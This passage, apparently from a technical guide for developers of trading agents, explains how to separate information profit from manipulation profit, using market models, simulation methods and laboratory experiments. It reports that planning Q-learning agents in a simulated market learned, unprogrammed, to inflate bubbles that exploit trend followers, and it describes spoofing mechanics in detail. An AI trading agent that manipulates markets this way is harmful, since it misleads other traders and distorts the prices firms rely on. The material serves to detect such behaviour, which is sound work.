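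But honest traders can have positive response gains too. Suppose the midpoint is $10.00 and the best ask is $10.05. A market maker offers shares at $10.03, and some customers who thought $10.05 was too expensive now buy. The market maker sells 1,000 shares and earns $30. If customers hadn't reacted to the lower price, it would have sold only 400 and earned $12. The response gain is $18, although the market maker misled nobody and its customers got a better price. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated market, an honest, patient market maker gained more from the price response than manipulative strategies did.

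An investor with correct information can also profit from other traders' response to its orders. Suppose research shows that a $10 share is worth $12, and the investor buys 1,000 shares. Other traders notice the buying and raise the price to $11. The investor then needs cash and sells, making $1,000 if we ignore the spread. Without the response, the investor would have made nothing. The other traders were right to raise the price, so this isn't distortion profit.

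The sign can also be wrong in the other direction. John Mulheren's alleged purchases of Gulf & Western became more expensive as they pushed the price up, while Boesky and Icahn benefited. A simulation that counted only the buyer's trading profit would show a negative response gain.

The sign shows only whether the trader gained or lost overall from other people's reactions. To tell whether a positive gain is distortion profit, a developer must also check whether those reactions were mistaken. In a simulator, the developer can compare the quotes with the asset's true value before and after others respond. This test would clear the investor, whose purchase moved the price closer to $12, but not Mani. It wouldn't settle every case, because a false order can mislead people about demand without changing anyone's estimate of value.

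### Matching the random draws

Simulated traders arrive at random times and make random choices, so an agent's profit differs between runs even when nothing else changes. A developer who wants to isolate the response has to make sure that both runs use the same random draws. The benefit follows from the formula for the variance of a difference:

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2cov(X, Y)

X is the profit with responses, Y is the profit without them, and the covariance measures how closely the two move together. Suppose each profit has a standard deviation of $50 and the true response gain is $4. If the runs are unrelated, the difference has a standard deviation of about $71, and the developer needs about 1,200 pairs of runs for a $4 gain to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If matching the draws raises the correlation to 0.98, the standard deviation falls to $10, and 24 pairs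 are enough.

Using the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its random draws, is usually not enough to give each decision the same draw in both runs. Suppose a trader reacts to the agent in the first run and draws a random number to choose an order size. In the second run that trader doesn't react, so the next trader gets that number instead, and every later draw also goes to a different decision. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in simulations of disease.

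Their solution is to give each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers, restart it from a known place at every time step, and give each simulated person a fixed position in it. A person then gets the same draw at the same moment in both runs, whatever anyone else has done. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of more than ten. The reduction may be smaller in a market, because one extra trade changes the order book for everyone who comes later.

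Wang and colleagues ran each market twice, once with a spoofer and once without, keeping the traders' arrival times, how much each trader wanted to hold the asset, and the asset's value the same in both runs. They ran 20,000 such pairs for each setting. In the markets with 28 traders, those who learned from the order book lost a combined 184 on average because of the spoofing, while those who ignored it gained 19. Because the conditions matched, the difference between runs came from reactions to the false orders.

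More runs don't make up for too little variety in market conditions. Nigmatulin and colleagues used 1,024 runs for each direction of trade in each part of their test, starting from 20 different trading days. When they used fewer than five days, their margins of error were often smaller but contained the full-sample result only 40% to 68% of the time. A developer who reran one quiet afternoon thousands of times could get a precise answer that was wrong for most other days.

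### Simulators whose traders react

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes replaying recorded orders as the most common way to test a trading strategy. Replay can include some mechanical impact, because a large purchase uses up the recorded shares on offer. But recorded traders don't react, so the response gain is always zero, and an agent that had learned to spoof elsewhere would look harmless.

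*ABIDES* (2019) introduced a simulator whose programs do react, and which also models delays in computation and communication. Balch and colleagues used it to compare the two approaches. They warn that it is unclear whether a market made up of such programs is realistic.

The response gain therefore depends heavily on which programs the developer includes. In Wang and colleagues' market, only the traders who learn from the order book react to false orders. In two of the study's 18 settings, all the traders chose to ignore the book, so false orders would have misled nobody. A developer could get a response gain of zero for a spoofer by leaving out the traders that spoofing works on.

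Generative models may reduce this problem by learning from market data how traders react. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five networks trained to predict the next message in a record of orders, much as language models predict the next word. All five responded to inserted orders on all five stocks, though nobody had programmed them to.

The networks' responses were far too strong, however. In real markets, price impact usually grows with the square root of order size. In the networks it grew faster, and for the chipmaker AMD it was four to seventeen times the real size. It also didn't fade realistically. Real impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak within one or two times the order's duration, and to about half after ten times. In four of the five networks, the AMD price stayed above its earlier peak after the buying had stopped. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively blame the networks'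 short memory, since a network that no longer retains the original price can't return to it.

These errors would distort the response gain. An informed buyer would appear to lose too much to price impact, and a manipulator who bought first and sold later would sell at a price that was still too high. Choosing the network whose orders look most realistic might not help, because the networks that best imitated ordinary order flow were sometimes the furthest from the square-root pattern.

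The benchmark is useful because it compares simulated responses with measurements from real markets. But its inserted orders all trade immediately. It doesn't test how a model responds to orders that someone displays and then cancels, so a model could pass and still produce wrong results for spoofing.

A generative model built to produce counterfactuals may also change the wrong variable. *DiffLOB* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) can generate the order book that would have followed if volatility or liquidity had been different. To measure a response gain, the developer needs to start both runs from the same market conditions and change only whether others respond to the agent.

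### Letting other traders adapt

In the comparisons so far, other traders follow the same rules in every run. Real traders who keep losing money eventually change their strategies, so Wang and colleagues let their simulated traders choose strategies again with the spoofer present. Fewer learned from the order book, but some still did in most settings, so spoofing could continue to work. The spoofer's response gain would probably be smaller, since fewer traders would react to its orders.

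Letting traders adapt to having their responses frozen can change the sign of the response gain. In Kyle's example, market makers who can't see the informed trader's orders lose an average of $1,000 per round. If they could learn from these losses, they might stop trading. The informed trader would then make nothing in the frozen market and $1,000 in the normal one, so the response gain would be $1,000 instead of −$1,000.

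To explain a profit that an agent has already made, the developer should therefore keep the other traders' rules fixed, because those were the traders the agent faced. To predict whether the strategy will keep making money, the developer should let the other traders adapt to the agent in the normal market, then freeze their new rules before measuring the response gain.

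## Profits that come from information and deception together

Some deceptions make money only because the trader has real information, or only because someone else might have it. In these cases, removing either the information or the deception changes how much the other earns, so rerunning the market without one of them can't determine how much of the profit came from each. Economists have studied several such cases in small models, mostly to find out whether manipulation can persist when everyone expects it.

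### Passing for an informed trader

*Stock Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) shows that an uninformed trader can profit just by buying shares and selling them again, as long as investors think the trader might be informed. This is possible even though all the traders in the model pursue their own interests and draw sensible conclusions from what they see.

In a hypothetical market, a share is worth $10 based on public information, and a large buyer occasionally appears. Half of these buyers have learned of news that will raise the value to $12, and the other half have no such news. Either kind can buy 1,000 shares from people who need cash, at an average of $10.40, before investors notice the large buyer. Investors then value the share at $11, halfway between $10 and $12. An uninformed buyer who sells at that price makes $600.

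The trick fails if informed buyers always wait for the news before selling, because an early sale would then show that the seller knew nothing. Chakraborty and Yilmaz (2004), in *Informed Manipulation*, note that Allen and Gale's result depends on restricting what the informed trader can do. According to *Can Stock Price Manipulation be Prevented by Granting More Freedom to Manipulators*, investors in the model learn which kind of trader they faced only when it is too late to act on it.

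The manipulator has no information, so the whole $600 is distortion profit. But an informed buyer who had to sell early would also make $600 with the same orders, prices and reactions from everyone else, so the response gain would be the same for both. A developer can at least check whether an agent's inputs included the news, which is much harder to establish for a human trader.

### Trading against one's own news

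In Kyle's model, an informed trader hides good news by buying less. Chakraborty and Yilmaz showed that a trader with enough time will sometimes hide it by selling.

In their model, one trader deals with competing market makers for a fixed number of rounds, after which everyone learns whether the asset is worth 0 or 1. The trader may already know the value or may be a noise trader, who trades for unrelated reasons, and the market makers can't tell which. In each round, the market makers post quotes at which they expect to break even, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model, and the trader buys one unit, sells one or does nothing.

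To see why bluffing has to occur, suppose that it never did. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, the trader is equally likely to be informed or not, and everyone trades in every round. Noise traders buy or sell at random. The market makers believe that informed traders always buy on good news and sell on bad news. The table compares two strategies for a trader who knows that the share is worth $100.

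| Round | Honest trader | Gain | Bluffer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys at $75.00 | $25.00 | Sells at $25.00 | −$75.00 |
| 2 | Buys at $83.33 | $16.67 | Buys at $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 3 | Buys at $90.00 | $10.00 | Buys at $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 4 | Buys at $94.44 | $5.56 | Buys at $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Total | | $57.22 | | $75.00 |

After a sale followed by a purchase, the market makers conclude that they are dealing with a noise trader, because no informed trader would do both. They return the price to $50 and keep it there. The honest trader can't make more than about $63, however many rounds there are, but the bluffer makes another $50 in each additional round. With four rounds or more, bluffing pays better, so the market makers' belief that nobody bluffs can't be right.

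Once market makers expect some bluffing, a sale convinces them less, and the bluff earns less than it does here. Chakraborty and Yilmaz prove that, with enough rounds, every equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone) still includes some trading in the wrong direction. The number of rounds needed depends on how likely the trader is to be a noise trader, but not on the details of how noise traders behave.

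Kyle's equilibrium contains no bluffing. Chakraborty and Yilmaz attribute their different result to the market's doubt about whether an informed trader is present, and report that it also holds when traders submit orders as they do in Kyle's model. In 2004, Kerry Back and Shmuel Baruch found bluffing in a model where the informed trader also chooses when to trade. Their market approaches Kyle's as uninformed orders become smaller and more frequent, which suggests that bluffing matters most in markets where a single order is large enough to attract attention.

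Bluffing helps even the informed traders who aren't bluffing at the time. It makes market makers less sure what any order means, so prices move less in response to trades and informed traders can trade more cheaply. Market makers break even on average, so these gains come from the noise traders.

### A leak that pays twice

A trader can also mislead others without trading against what the trader knows. Markus Brunnermeier's 2005 article *Information Leakage and Market Efficiency* analyses the case of a trader who gets an imprecise tip before a public announcement.

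In another invented example, a share trades at $10 and a trader gets a tip that tomorrow's earnings will add $2 to its value. The trader knows that such tips are usually exaggerated and expects only $1. The trader buys at an average of $10.50, and the price rises. The next day the company announces earnings worth $1, so the share should trade at $11. But the previous day's buying was heavier than these earnings justify, so other traders think somebody may also have known about a promising new product, and the price settles at $11.30.

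The trader knows that no such person existed, because the extra buying was the trader's own response to an exaggerated tip. By selling at $11.30, the trader makes 80 cents a share. The first 50 cents is information profit. The other 30 cents is both information profit and distortion profit, because the trader caused the other traders' mistake and knows about it.

Anyone who trades on a tip might accidentally make it harder for others to learn from past prices. In Brunnermeier's model, the trader does this deliberately by buying more before the announcement than the tip alone would justify. Each purchase serves both to profit from the tip and to obscure what others can learn from prices, so the developer can't delete the manipulative orders and keep the honest ones. Searching the records for deliberate losses won't help either. Chakraborty and Yilmaz point out that an earlier draft of the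 model involves no trades that lose money in the short term.

Brunnermeier concluded that leaks make prices more informative before an announcement but less informative in the long run. He used this to support Regulation Fair Disclosure, the US rule against companies giving important news to selected investors first.

### Sales that lower the company's value

In all these models, the asset is worth the same whatever the trader does. Goldstein and Guembel (2008) drop that assumption in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*. They study a company that uses trading in its own shares to help decide whether to invest in a project. A speculator may know whether the project is good, but the company doesn't, so it takes heavy selling as a sign of bad news. Their main result is that a speculator who doesn't know whether the project is good may sell anyway.

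In a simplified version with invented numbers, a share is worth $10 without the project. The project is equally likely to add $4 a share or take away $3, so going ahead without further information adds an average of 50 cents a share. Half the time, the speculator knows which it will be, and the speculator's orders guide the company to the right decision, so the share is worth $12 on average. The other half of the time, the speculator knows nothing and sells, the company cancels the project, and the share is worth $10. The price therefore starts at $11.

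Goldstein and Guembel identify two sources of profit for an uninformed speculator who sells short. Suppose the speculator borrows a share and sells it at $11, and the sale goes unnoticed because somebody else happens to be buying. The first source is the speculator's knowledge that no informed trader is present. The $11 price includes the chance that an informed trader will guide the company, so without one the share is worth only $10.50, and the speculator has already gained 50 cents. The second is that further selling makes the company cancel the project, which lowers the share's value to $10 and earns the speculator another 50 cents.

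Given what it can see, the company is right to cancel. When it sees heavy selling, the project has a two-thirds chance of being bad, and going ahead would lose 67 cents a share on average. Cancelling is a mistake only when the seller knew nothing.

The same strategy doesn't work with purchases. Buying might persuade the company to invest in a bad project, but that would lower the value of the shares the manipulator had just bought. Goldstein and Guembel think this difference justifies restricting short sales. They expect manipulation where the project is not too attractive to begin with, its outcome is very uncertain, or the company expects to learn a lot from the market. The manipulation can work even if the company isn't watching the price, because a low price can also cut off its access to capital.

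In this example, an honest seller who knows the project is bad places the same orders at the same prices and also makes $1 a share. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015), in *Feedback Effects*, explain why the honest seller doesn't make more. When companies learn from prices, they make better decisions, which raises the profit from buying on good news and lowers the profit from selling on bad news. If the company had ignored the selling and gone ahead, the share would have been worth $7 and the honest seller would have made $4, while the manipulator would have made 50 cents.

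| Seller | Profit when the company reacts | Profit when it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the project is bad | $1.00 | $4.00 | −$3.00 |
| Knows nothing | $1.00 | $0.50 | +$0.50 |

A developer can distinguish two sellers with identical trading records by rerunning the simulation while holding both the company's decision and the other traders' quotes fixed. Many simulators generate the asset's value in advance, so an agent can't learn this strategy in them and a developer can't use them to test for it.

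### How much profit to assign to a bluff

Suppose a trading agent has good news about a share and can also bluff. A developer runs it with and without the news, and with and without the ability to bluff. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Without the bluff | With the bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Without the information | $0 | −$200 |
| With the information | $1,000 | $1,400 |

An agent that bluffs without the information loses $200, because misleading people doesn't help it if it doesn't know which way to trade afterwards. With the information alone it earns $1,000, and with both it earns $1,400. The value of each therefore depends on the order in which the developer adds them: whichever comes second adds more, $400 for the bluff and $1,600 for the information. Separately, the two earn a total of $800, so the other $600 comes from having both.

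The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, averages over all the orders in which the sources could be added. With two sources there are two orders:

bluff: (−200 + 400)/2 = $100

information: (1,000 + 1,600)/2 = $1,300

The two shares add up to the $1,400 the agent made. The Shapley method splits the joint $600 in half. It is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that two sources with the same effect on every combination get the same share. Shapley was thinking of partners with equal standing. Nothing about markets requires half of a profit that depends on both information and deception to count as honest. A developer could assign the whole $600 to either source, and the shares would still add up to $1,400.

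The average also depends on how the developer counts sources. Suppose the news comes in two parts, each useless without the other. If the developer treats them as separate sources, there are six possible orders. The bluff gains $400 in each of the two orders where it comes last and loses $200 in each of the other four. Its average falls from $100 to zero, although the agent has done the same things and earned the same money.

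In the four-round market, the bluff's Shapley value is negative even though bluffing raises the informed trader's profit. An uninformed trader who copied the bluff would expect to lose $25, by selling a share worth $50 on average for $25 and then buying at a fair price. The informed trader makes $57.22 honestly and $75 by bluffing. The bluff therefore changes profit by −$25 without the information and by +$17.78 with it, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, −$3.61. A penalty on positive Shapley values would not discourage the bluff.

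For training, the value of adding the bluff last is more useful than the average, because the agent already has its information and chooses only whether to bluff. In the first example, that value is $400. A court that wanted to take away the proceeds of a bluff would probably also ask what the trader would have earned by trading honestly. But it would first have to decide whether the bluff was illegal, which no division of the $1,400 can settle. Kyle and Viswanathan, for instance, class bluffing as benign for reasons unrelated to its share of the profit.

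### AI speculators and trend followers

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have found learning agents that profit from information and deception together. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market with three main groups. Trend followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing but can't trade enough to keep the price right. A few large speculators have information about the asset's value.

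The speculators would profit by buying together, letting the trend followers push the price higher still, and then selling together. Dou identifies two reasons why this is harder than running an ordinary cartel. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would rather sell before the others than stick to the plan. And if no large bubble forms, it is hard to punish anyone who broke the agreement.

The agents learn by a version of Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the profit to expect from each action in each situation. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, the agent updates one entry:

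Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the weight on new experience, γ discounts later rewards, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ available in the new situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries another, less often as training goes on. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls the basic version reactive because it responds only to past outcomes. The manipulation study adds planning, which helps the agent anticipate how events will develop.

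Goldstein describes a typical result in which the asset's value rises, the agents buy and drive the price well above the new value, and then they sell until the price comes back down to it. The trend followers lose money both as the price rises and as it falls. The agents don't communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. According to Dou, they settle on rules in which certain price movements trigger a change in behaviour, and the resulting bubbles are most damaging when trend following is strong.

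Agents without planning did not trade this way, which is good evidence that planning matters. In an earlier study by the same three economists, such agents learned a simpler strategy: those with information avoided trading on it aggressively, which kept profits high for all of them. When the market was quiet, they avoided aggressive trading because it triggered retaliation. When it was very noisy, they avoided it because of a few bad experiences, a result Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". The profits looked collusive in both cases, so high profits alone wouldn't show that an agent had learned a scheme.

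To separate the planning agents' information profit from their distortion profit, the developer would need another run in which the speculators trade honestly. Suppose the value of a share rises from $10 to $11, and the speculators buy at an average of $10.50 and sell at an average of $12. It seems natural to count the 50 cents between the purchase price and the new value as information profit, but the $1 above that value may not all be distortion profit. Trend followers might have pushed the price to $11.60 even if the speculators had bought no more than the news justified, and selling an overpriced share because one knows its value is honest informed trading.

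Goldstein argues that AI agents are less likely than people to behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, because they don't distinguish between the two. That is a fair point about Q-learning, but it doesn't make the simulated market realistic. The results depend on trend followers who keep chasing prices and arbitrageurs who can't stop them, and in a real market both might adapt.

Other work supports parts of the finding. In 1990 Bradford De Long and three colleagues showed that rational speculators can amplify trend followers' trading. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives the same result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by a formula. Trend following can also be rational. In a later paper, Chakraborty and Yilmaz add traders who have good reason to follow an insider, even though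 the insider may be bluffing. A 2025 JOIM conference abstract describes a simulation in which the victims are also learning agents. The better-informed agents distort what the others learn, and local price bubbles form.

### Whether bluffing pays for research

The defence of bluffing as a way to pay for research relies on a point Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made in 1980. If prices revealed all information immediately, nobody could recover the cost of research, so research would stop and prices would soon have nothing to reveal. Hardly anyone objects when the trader in Kyle's model hides information by buying less, and selling first may seem like a more aggressive way to do the same thing. Professional traders also know that others bluff and can allow for it.

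Chakraborty and Yilmaz's model supports some of this. Bluffing raises informed traders' profits and makes prices less sensitive to each order. But the chance that the trader is informed is fixed in advance, so the model can't show whether the extra profit pays for any extra research. It does show that bluffing makes prices less informative. In the four-round market, where the share is worth $100, the bluff raises the trader's profit from $57 to $75 but leaves the price at $50, when honest trading would have brought it to $94. These numbers exaggerate the damage because the market makers in that example don't expect a bluff, but prices would still be less informative if they did.

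The defence also applies to only some of the traders in these models. An analyst who spent months studying a company might do less research without the chance to bluff. But Brunnermeier's trader received a tip about something the company was going to announce anyway, so paying that trader more produces little or no new information. Allen and Gale's manipulator and Goldstein and Guembel's uninformed seller know nothing, and profit because others think they might know something. If anything, these two traders make research less valuable, because companies and investors learn to take less notice of real warnings.

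The harm a misleading price does depends largely on who uses it before it is corrected. If a bluff lasts ten minutes and then gives way to a price that reflects the trader's news, the main losers are the people who traded during those ten minutes. In Goldstein and Guembel's model, the company cancels a project that was worth pursuing on average, and its shareholders bear the loss whether or not they traded. The planning agents have information, and their profits might pay for more of it, but they push the price past the value they know to be correct. A company that raised money or chose its investments during one of their bubbles would rely on a price that the market's best-informed traders had deliberately distorted.

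## Measuring harm to price accuracy and liquidity

Kyle and Viswanathan would call a scheme manipulation only if it makes prices less accurate and markets less liquid. To apply this definition to a trading agent, a developer has to measure both harms by comparing a market that contains the agent with the same market without it.

### Measures for a simulated market

In a simulator the developer usually knows the asset's value v at every moment, and can compare it with the price p. Over N moments, two common measures are:

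average error = (1/N) Σ |p − v|

root-mean-square error = √[(1/N) Σ (p − v)²]

The root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight than the average error does. If the price is wrong by one cent nine times and by eleven cents once, the average error is 2 cents and the root-mean-square error is 3.6 cents. The usual measures of liquidity are the spread and the *depth*, the number of shares waiting in the order book near the midpoint. The harm is the change in each measure when the developer adds the agent and keeps the random draws the same.

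It isn't always obvious which value to use as v. In the spoofing study by Wang and colleagues, the asset's value moves 5% of the way back to its long-run average at every step, and traders' holdings pay off at the value on step 10,000. Even a hundred steps before the end, the current value has a weight of only 0.6% in the best forecast of the payoff. Wang and colleagues therefore measure pricing error against the forecast, and find errors below about 200. The current value is typically 1,000 or more from its average of 100,000, so a developer who used it as v would measure much larger errors even if the market priced the asset sensibly.

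Root-mean-square error can also barely change when an agent pushes prices steadily in one direction. Suppose errors average zero and have a root-mean-square size of 150. If an agent raises every price by 10, the root-mean-square error rises only to √(150² + 10²), or about 150.3, which looks harmless. The average price difference between the two runs would be the full 10.

Displayed depth is a worse measure, because a spoofer's orders increase it. In the smaller of Wang and colleagues' markets, the book holds about 12 units on each side, and the spoofer displays a buy order for 200. Depth on the buy side rises almost eighteenfold, although the spoofer always cancels before anyone can sell to it. Excluding the agent's own orders fixes this, but it also omits the liquidity the agent supplies if it is an honest market maker. Excluding every canceled order would be no better, because it would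 omit most orders. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders canceled 95% of Nasdaq limit orders, half of them within a second. The developer can instead measure how far above the midpoint other traders bought, or how far below it they sold, on trades of a given size.

### When nobody knows the true value

In real markets, researchers often use a later price in place of the true value. If a share closes at $10.30 and opens the next morning at $10.00, they might count the 30-cent difference as an error in the closing price. But overnight news could also explain the fall. And if the distortion lasts, the later price is distorted too.

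The second problem can be large. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events and a price of 60% implies a 60% chance that the event will happen. They used random bets to push the price up by five percentage points in a third of the markets and down by five in another third, and left the rest alone. The gap between the first two groups started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

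The bets were random, so the whole gap was distortion. Someone who took the price a week later as the true value would have measured only the 2.5 points that had disappeared by then, a quarter of the distortion.

Most of these markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Manifold's traders played partly for reputation and charity. A follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. They also seemed to recover faster when another forecasting site covered the same question, reversing 47% of the change in a week compared with 23% otherwise, though that difference was only marginally significant. Prices of shares in large companies may recover even faster. In an older experiment by Colin Camerer, which Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the effect of large racetrack bets on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes,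 but Camerer canceled the bets before the race.

A developer could use the same method by choosing at random which shares an agent trades each day. This would work well for liquidity, because spreads are visible for both the traded and untraded shares. It would also show how far the agent moved prices, but not whether it moved them closer to the true value. Rasooly and Rozzi could call their effect a distortion only because they knew their bets were not based on information.

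Studying known manipulators doesn't solve the problem either. In *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš write that prosecutors catch a small and unrepresentative share of manipulators, so they built a laboratory market.

### Closing-price manipulation in the laboratory

Many contracts and fees depend on a share's closing price. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš describe how managers at RT Capital, a Canadian investment firm, bought shares in Multibank at the end of February 1999. The managers lost about $1,200 by overpaying, but the higher closing price added $3.2 million to the reported value of the firm's holding.

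The experiment recreated this incentive with 96 students, split into eight sessions of 12. In each session, they traded a share over 16 periods of 200 seconds. The share was worth 20, 40 or 80 units of an experimental currency. Half the traders learned one value that it didn't have and half learned the other, so together they had enough information to work out the right one.

In four of the sessions, a randomly chosen trader became a manipulator in half the periods and received

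15 × (closing price − median price) + 250

The others knew that this would happen in some periods but not which. Two more sessions had no manipulators. In the last two, one trader per period could choose to manipulate. That trader would lose 15 times the price difference, instead of gaining it, if at least eight of the other 11 guessed that manipulation had taken place. The table shows the changes relative to the sessions without manipulators. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

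| Periods | Pricing error | Spread, percentage points | Depth, shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator possible but absent | +1.8* | +8.5 | −5.2 |
| Manipulator present | +4.8 | +10.4 | −5.3 |
| Manipulator possible, with a penalty | +1.0* | +9.3 | −3.8* |

These effects are large, given a baseline spread of about 20% of the share price and a baseline depth of about 16 shares. Manipulators often sold in the middle of a period to raise cash and then bought heavily in the last ten seconds. Some other traders seem to have offered extra shares near the end, hoping to sell to a manipulator at a high price, but they didn't offer enough to stop the distortion. When a manipulator was present, the other traders correctly guessed so only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

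The manipulators harmed both price accuracy and liquidity, but most of the harm to liquidity came from traders' suspicion that a manipulator might be present. That suspicion alone widened spreads by 8.5 points, and an actual manipulator added only about two more. Depth barely changed. If a developer tested an agent in a market where traders were already suspicious, and compared runs with and without it, they would find almost no effect on liquidity and might judge the agent harmless.

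Comerton-Forde and Putniņš attribute the wider spreads to uncertainty about the share's value, which is harder to work out from other people's trading when some orders may come from a manipulator.

Only two sessions had no manipulators, though, and the traders in them didn't have to guess whether anyone was manipulating. Having to guess may have distracted the other groups or made them more cautious. The experiment also adapts a 1988 design by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, whose main finding was that traders can combine scattered clues into an accurate price. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) largely failed to replicate that finding in a bigger experiment, although it found accurate prices under a modified design. Laboratory prices may therefore be an unreliable standard of accuracy even without a manipulator.

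### Manipulators who make prices more accurate

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter found in a similar experiment in 2006 that manipulators could not distort prices, even though six of the 12 traders were manipulators. The other six traded against them. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš attribute the different results to the manipulators' goals and pay. Manipulators in the 2006 experiment tried to influence the price throughout each period, and their trading losses reduced their pay. A closing-price manipulator has to hold the price up for only a few seconds, and in Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's experiment, trading losses didn't reduce the manipulator's pay.

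Porter later helped to show that manipulation throughout a market's life can also succeed. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), well-funded manipulators whose only aim was to manipulate prices destroyed the information in them.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, go further and argue that the prospect of manipulation can improve prices. They take a model like Kyle's and add a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target. Market makers can allow for the average target, which other traders know. Because other traders don't know the exact target, the manipulator's orders look like random uninformed trading. That makes information more profitable and encourages more people to look for it.

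Kyle's example can illustrate this. The news has a standard deviation of $2 a share, and uninformed orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Suppose that anyone can learn the news by paying $800 for research. If n traders do so, each earns on average

σvσu/[(n + 1)√n]

One trader who researched the news would earn $1,000 before the cost of the research. Two would earn only $471 each, which is less than the research costs, so only one does it. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders double the standard deviation of uninformed trading to 2,000 shares, two researchers would earn $943 each and three would earn $577 each. A second trader then pays for the research, but a third would still lose money by doing so.

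| | Root-mean-square pricing error | Price impact per share |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | $1.41 | 0.100 cents |
| Manipulator, nobody adapts | $2.24 | 0.100 cents |
| Market makers and the first researcher adapt | $1.41 | 0.050 cents |
| A second trader also does the research | $1.15 | 0.047 cents |

In the last row, accuracy and liquidity are both better than without the manipulator, who pays for the improvement by losing $1,414 on average. Using the double test, the developer would find harm to accuracy if everyone else's behaviour were kept fixed, but no harm to either measure if everyone could adapt.

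Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* draws the same distinction. A manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else behaves the same. But averaged over the manipulator's possible goals, prices are more accurate when traders expect manipulation. Hanson says that laboratory experiments have confirmed this prediction. The 2006 experiment shows that traders can resist manipulation, but it gave them clues much as Comerton-Forde and Putniņš did. If traders couldn't pay for more information, neither experiment tests whether the presence of manipulators leads others to do more research.

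The argument also depends on others knowing roughly what to expect. A newly trained agent with an unfamiliar strategy is closer to the second row of the table, at least at first. And an accurate price helps only if people use it. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people playing managers relied too little on market prices when they suspected manipulation, even when there was none.

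### Spoofing traders who learn from the order book

In the simulated market of Wang and colleagues, false orders mislead only the traders who learn from the order book. To judge whether a bid at price P will succeed, a learning trader calculates

(A + S)/(A + S + R)

where A is the number of accepted bids at or below P, S is the number of sell orders at or below P, and R is the number of rejected bids at or above P. The trader multiplies this chance by the gain from buying at P, and picks the price with the highest result.

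Suppose a share is worth $10.20 to the trader. From recent orders, the trader estimates an 80% chance of buying at $10.00 and a 90% chance at $10.05. The expected gains are 16 cents and 13.5 cents, so the trader bids $10.00. A spoofer then displays a large buy order at $10.00, just below the best bid. If A + S was 8 and R was 2, and the spoofer's order counts as 200 more rejected bids, the estimated chance of buying at $10.00 falls to 8/210, or about 4%. The trader now bids $10.05. The spoofer moves the false order up behind the new best bid, and the next learning trader sees even stronger demand.

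In the simulations, spoofing raised prices in every setting with learning traders, and the rise was larger in markets with 28 traders than with 65. The rise tended to grow when most traders learned from the order book, because they confirmed each other's mistake, and it faded when most traders ignored the book. In the larger markets, learning traders lost a combined 238 on average and the others gained 40. The net loss of about 200 is less than half a percent of traders' total gains from trading, which were roughly 43,000.

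The losses could be much bigger when traders changed their strategies in response. In one of the larger markets, about a third of traders used the order book before the spoofer arrived. Afterwards, in the only stable outcome the search found, nobody used it, and total gains fell by about 5%, from around 42,300 to 40,091. In another, the search found two stable outcomes. Total gains fell by 1.5% if some traders kept using the book and by 7% if they all stopped. Markets where traders learn from the book generally have smaller pricing errors too, so abandoning it usually makes prices less accurate as well.

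A separate test suggests that losing information is enough to explain a fall of this size. Wang and colleagues hid the four best prices on each side of the order book in one volatile market with no spoofer present. Traders stopped learning from the book, and their gains fell by about 5%.

These figures don't apply to every market. In two settings where traders had very poor information of their own, total gains rose slightly with spoofing. The simulated spoofer also reacts instantly, so its false orders never trade, which a real spoofer can't guarantee. In later simulations, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in highly liquid markets. A developer who tests an agent only in such a market may miss the harm it would do elsewhere.

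### Choosing the time horizon

The same strategy can pass the double test over one period and fail it over another. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10.00 to $10.10 (all figures here are invented averages). An agent buys immediately, and the price gets close to $10.10 within a minute, rather than the several minutes it would have taken without the agent. But the agent keeps buying, trend followers join in, and the price stays well above $10.10 until the agent sells in the afternoon. Market makers who lose money to the agent widen their spreads.

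| | First minute, without agent | First minute, with agent | Whole day, without agent | Whole day, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing error | 10 cents | 4 cents | 1 cent | 15 cents |
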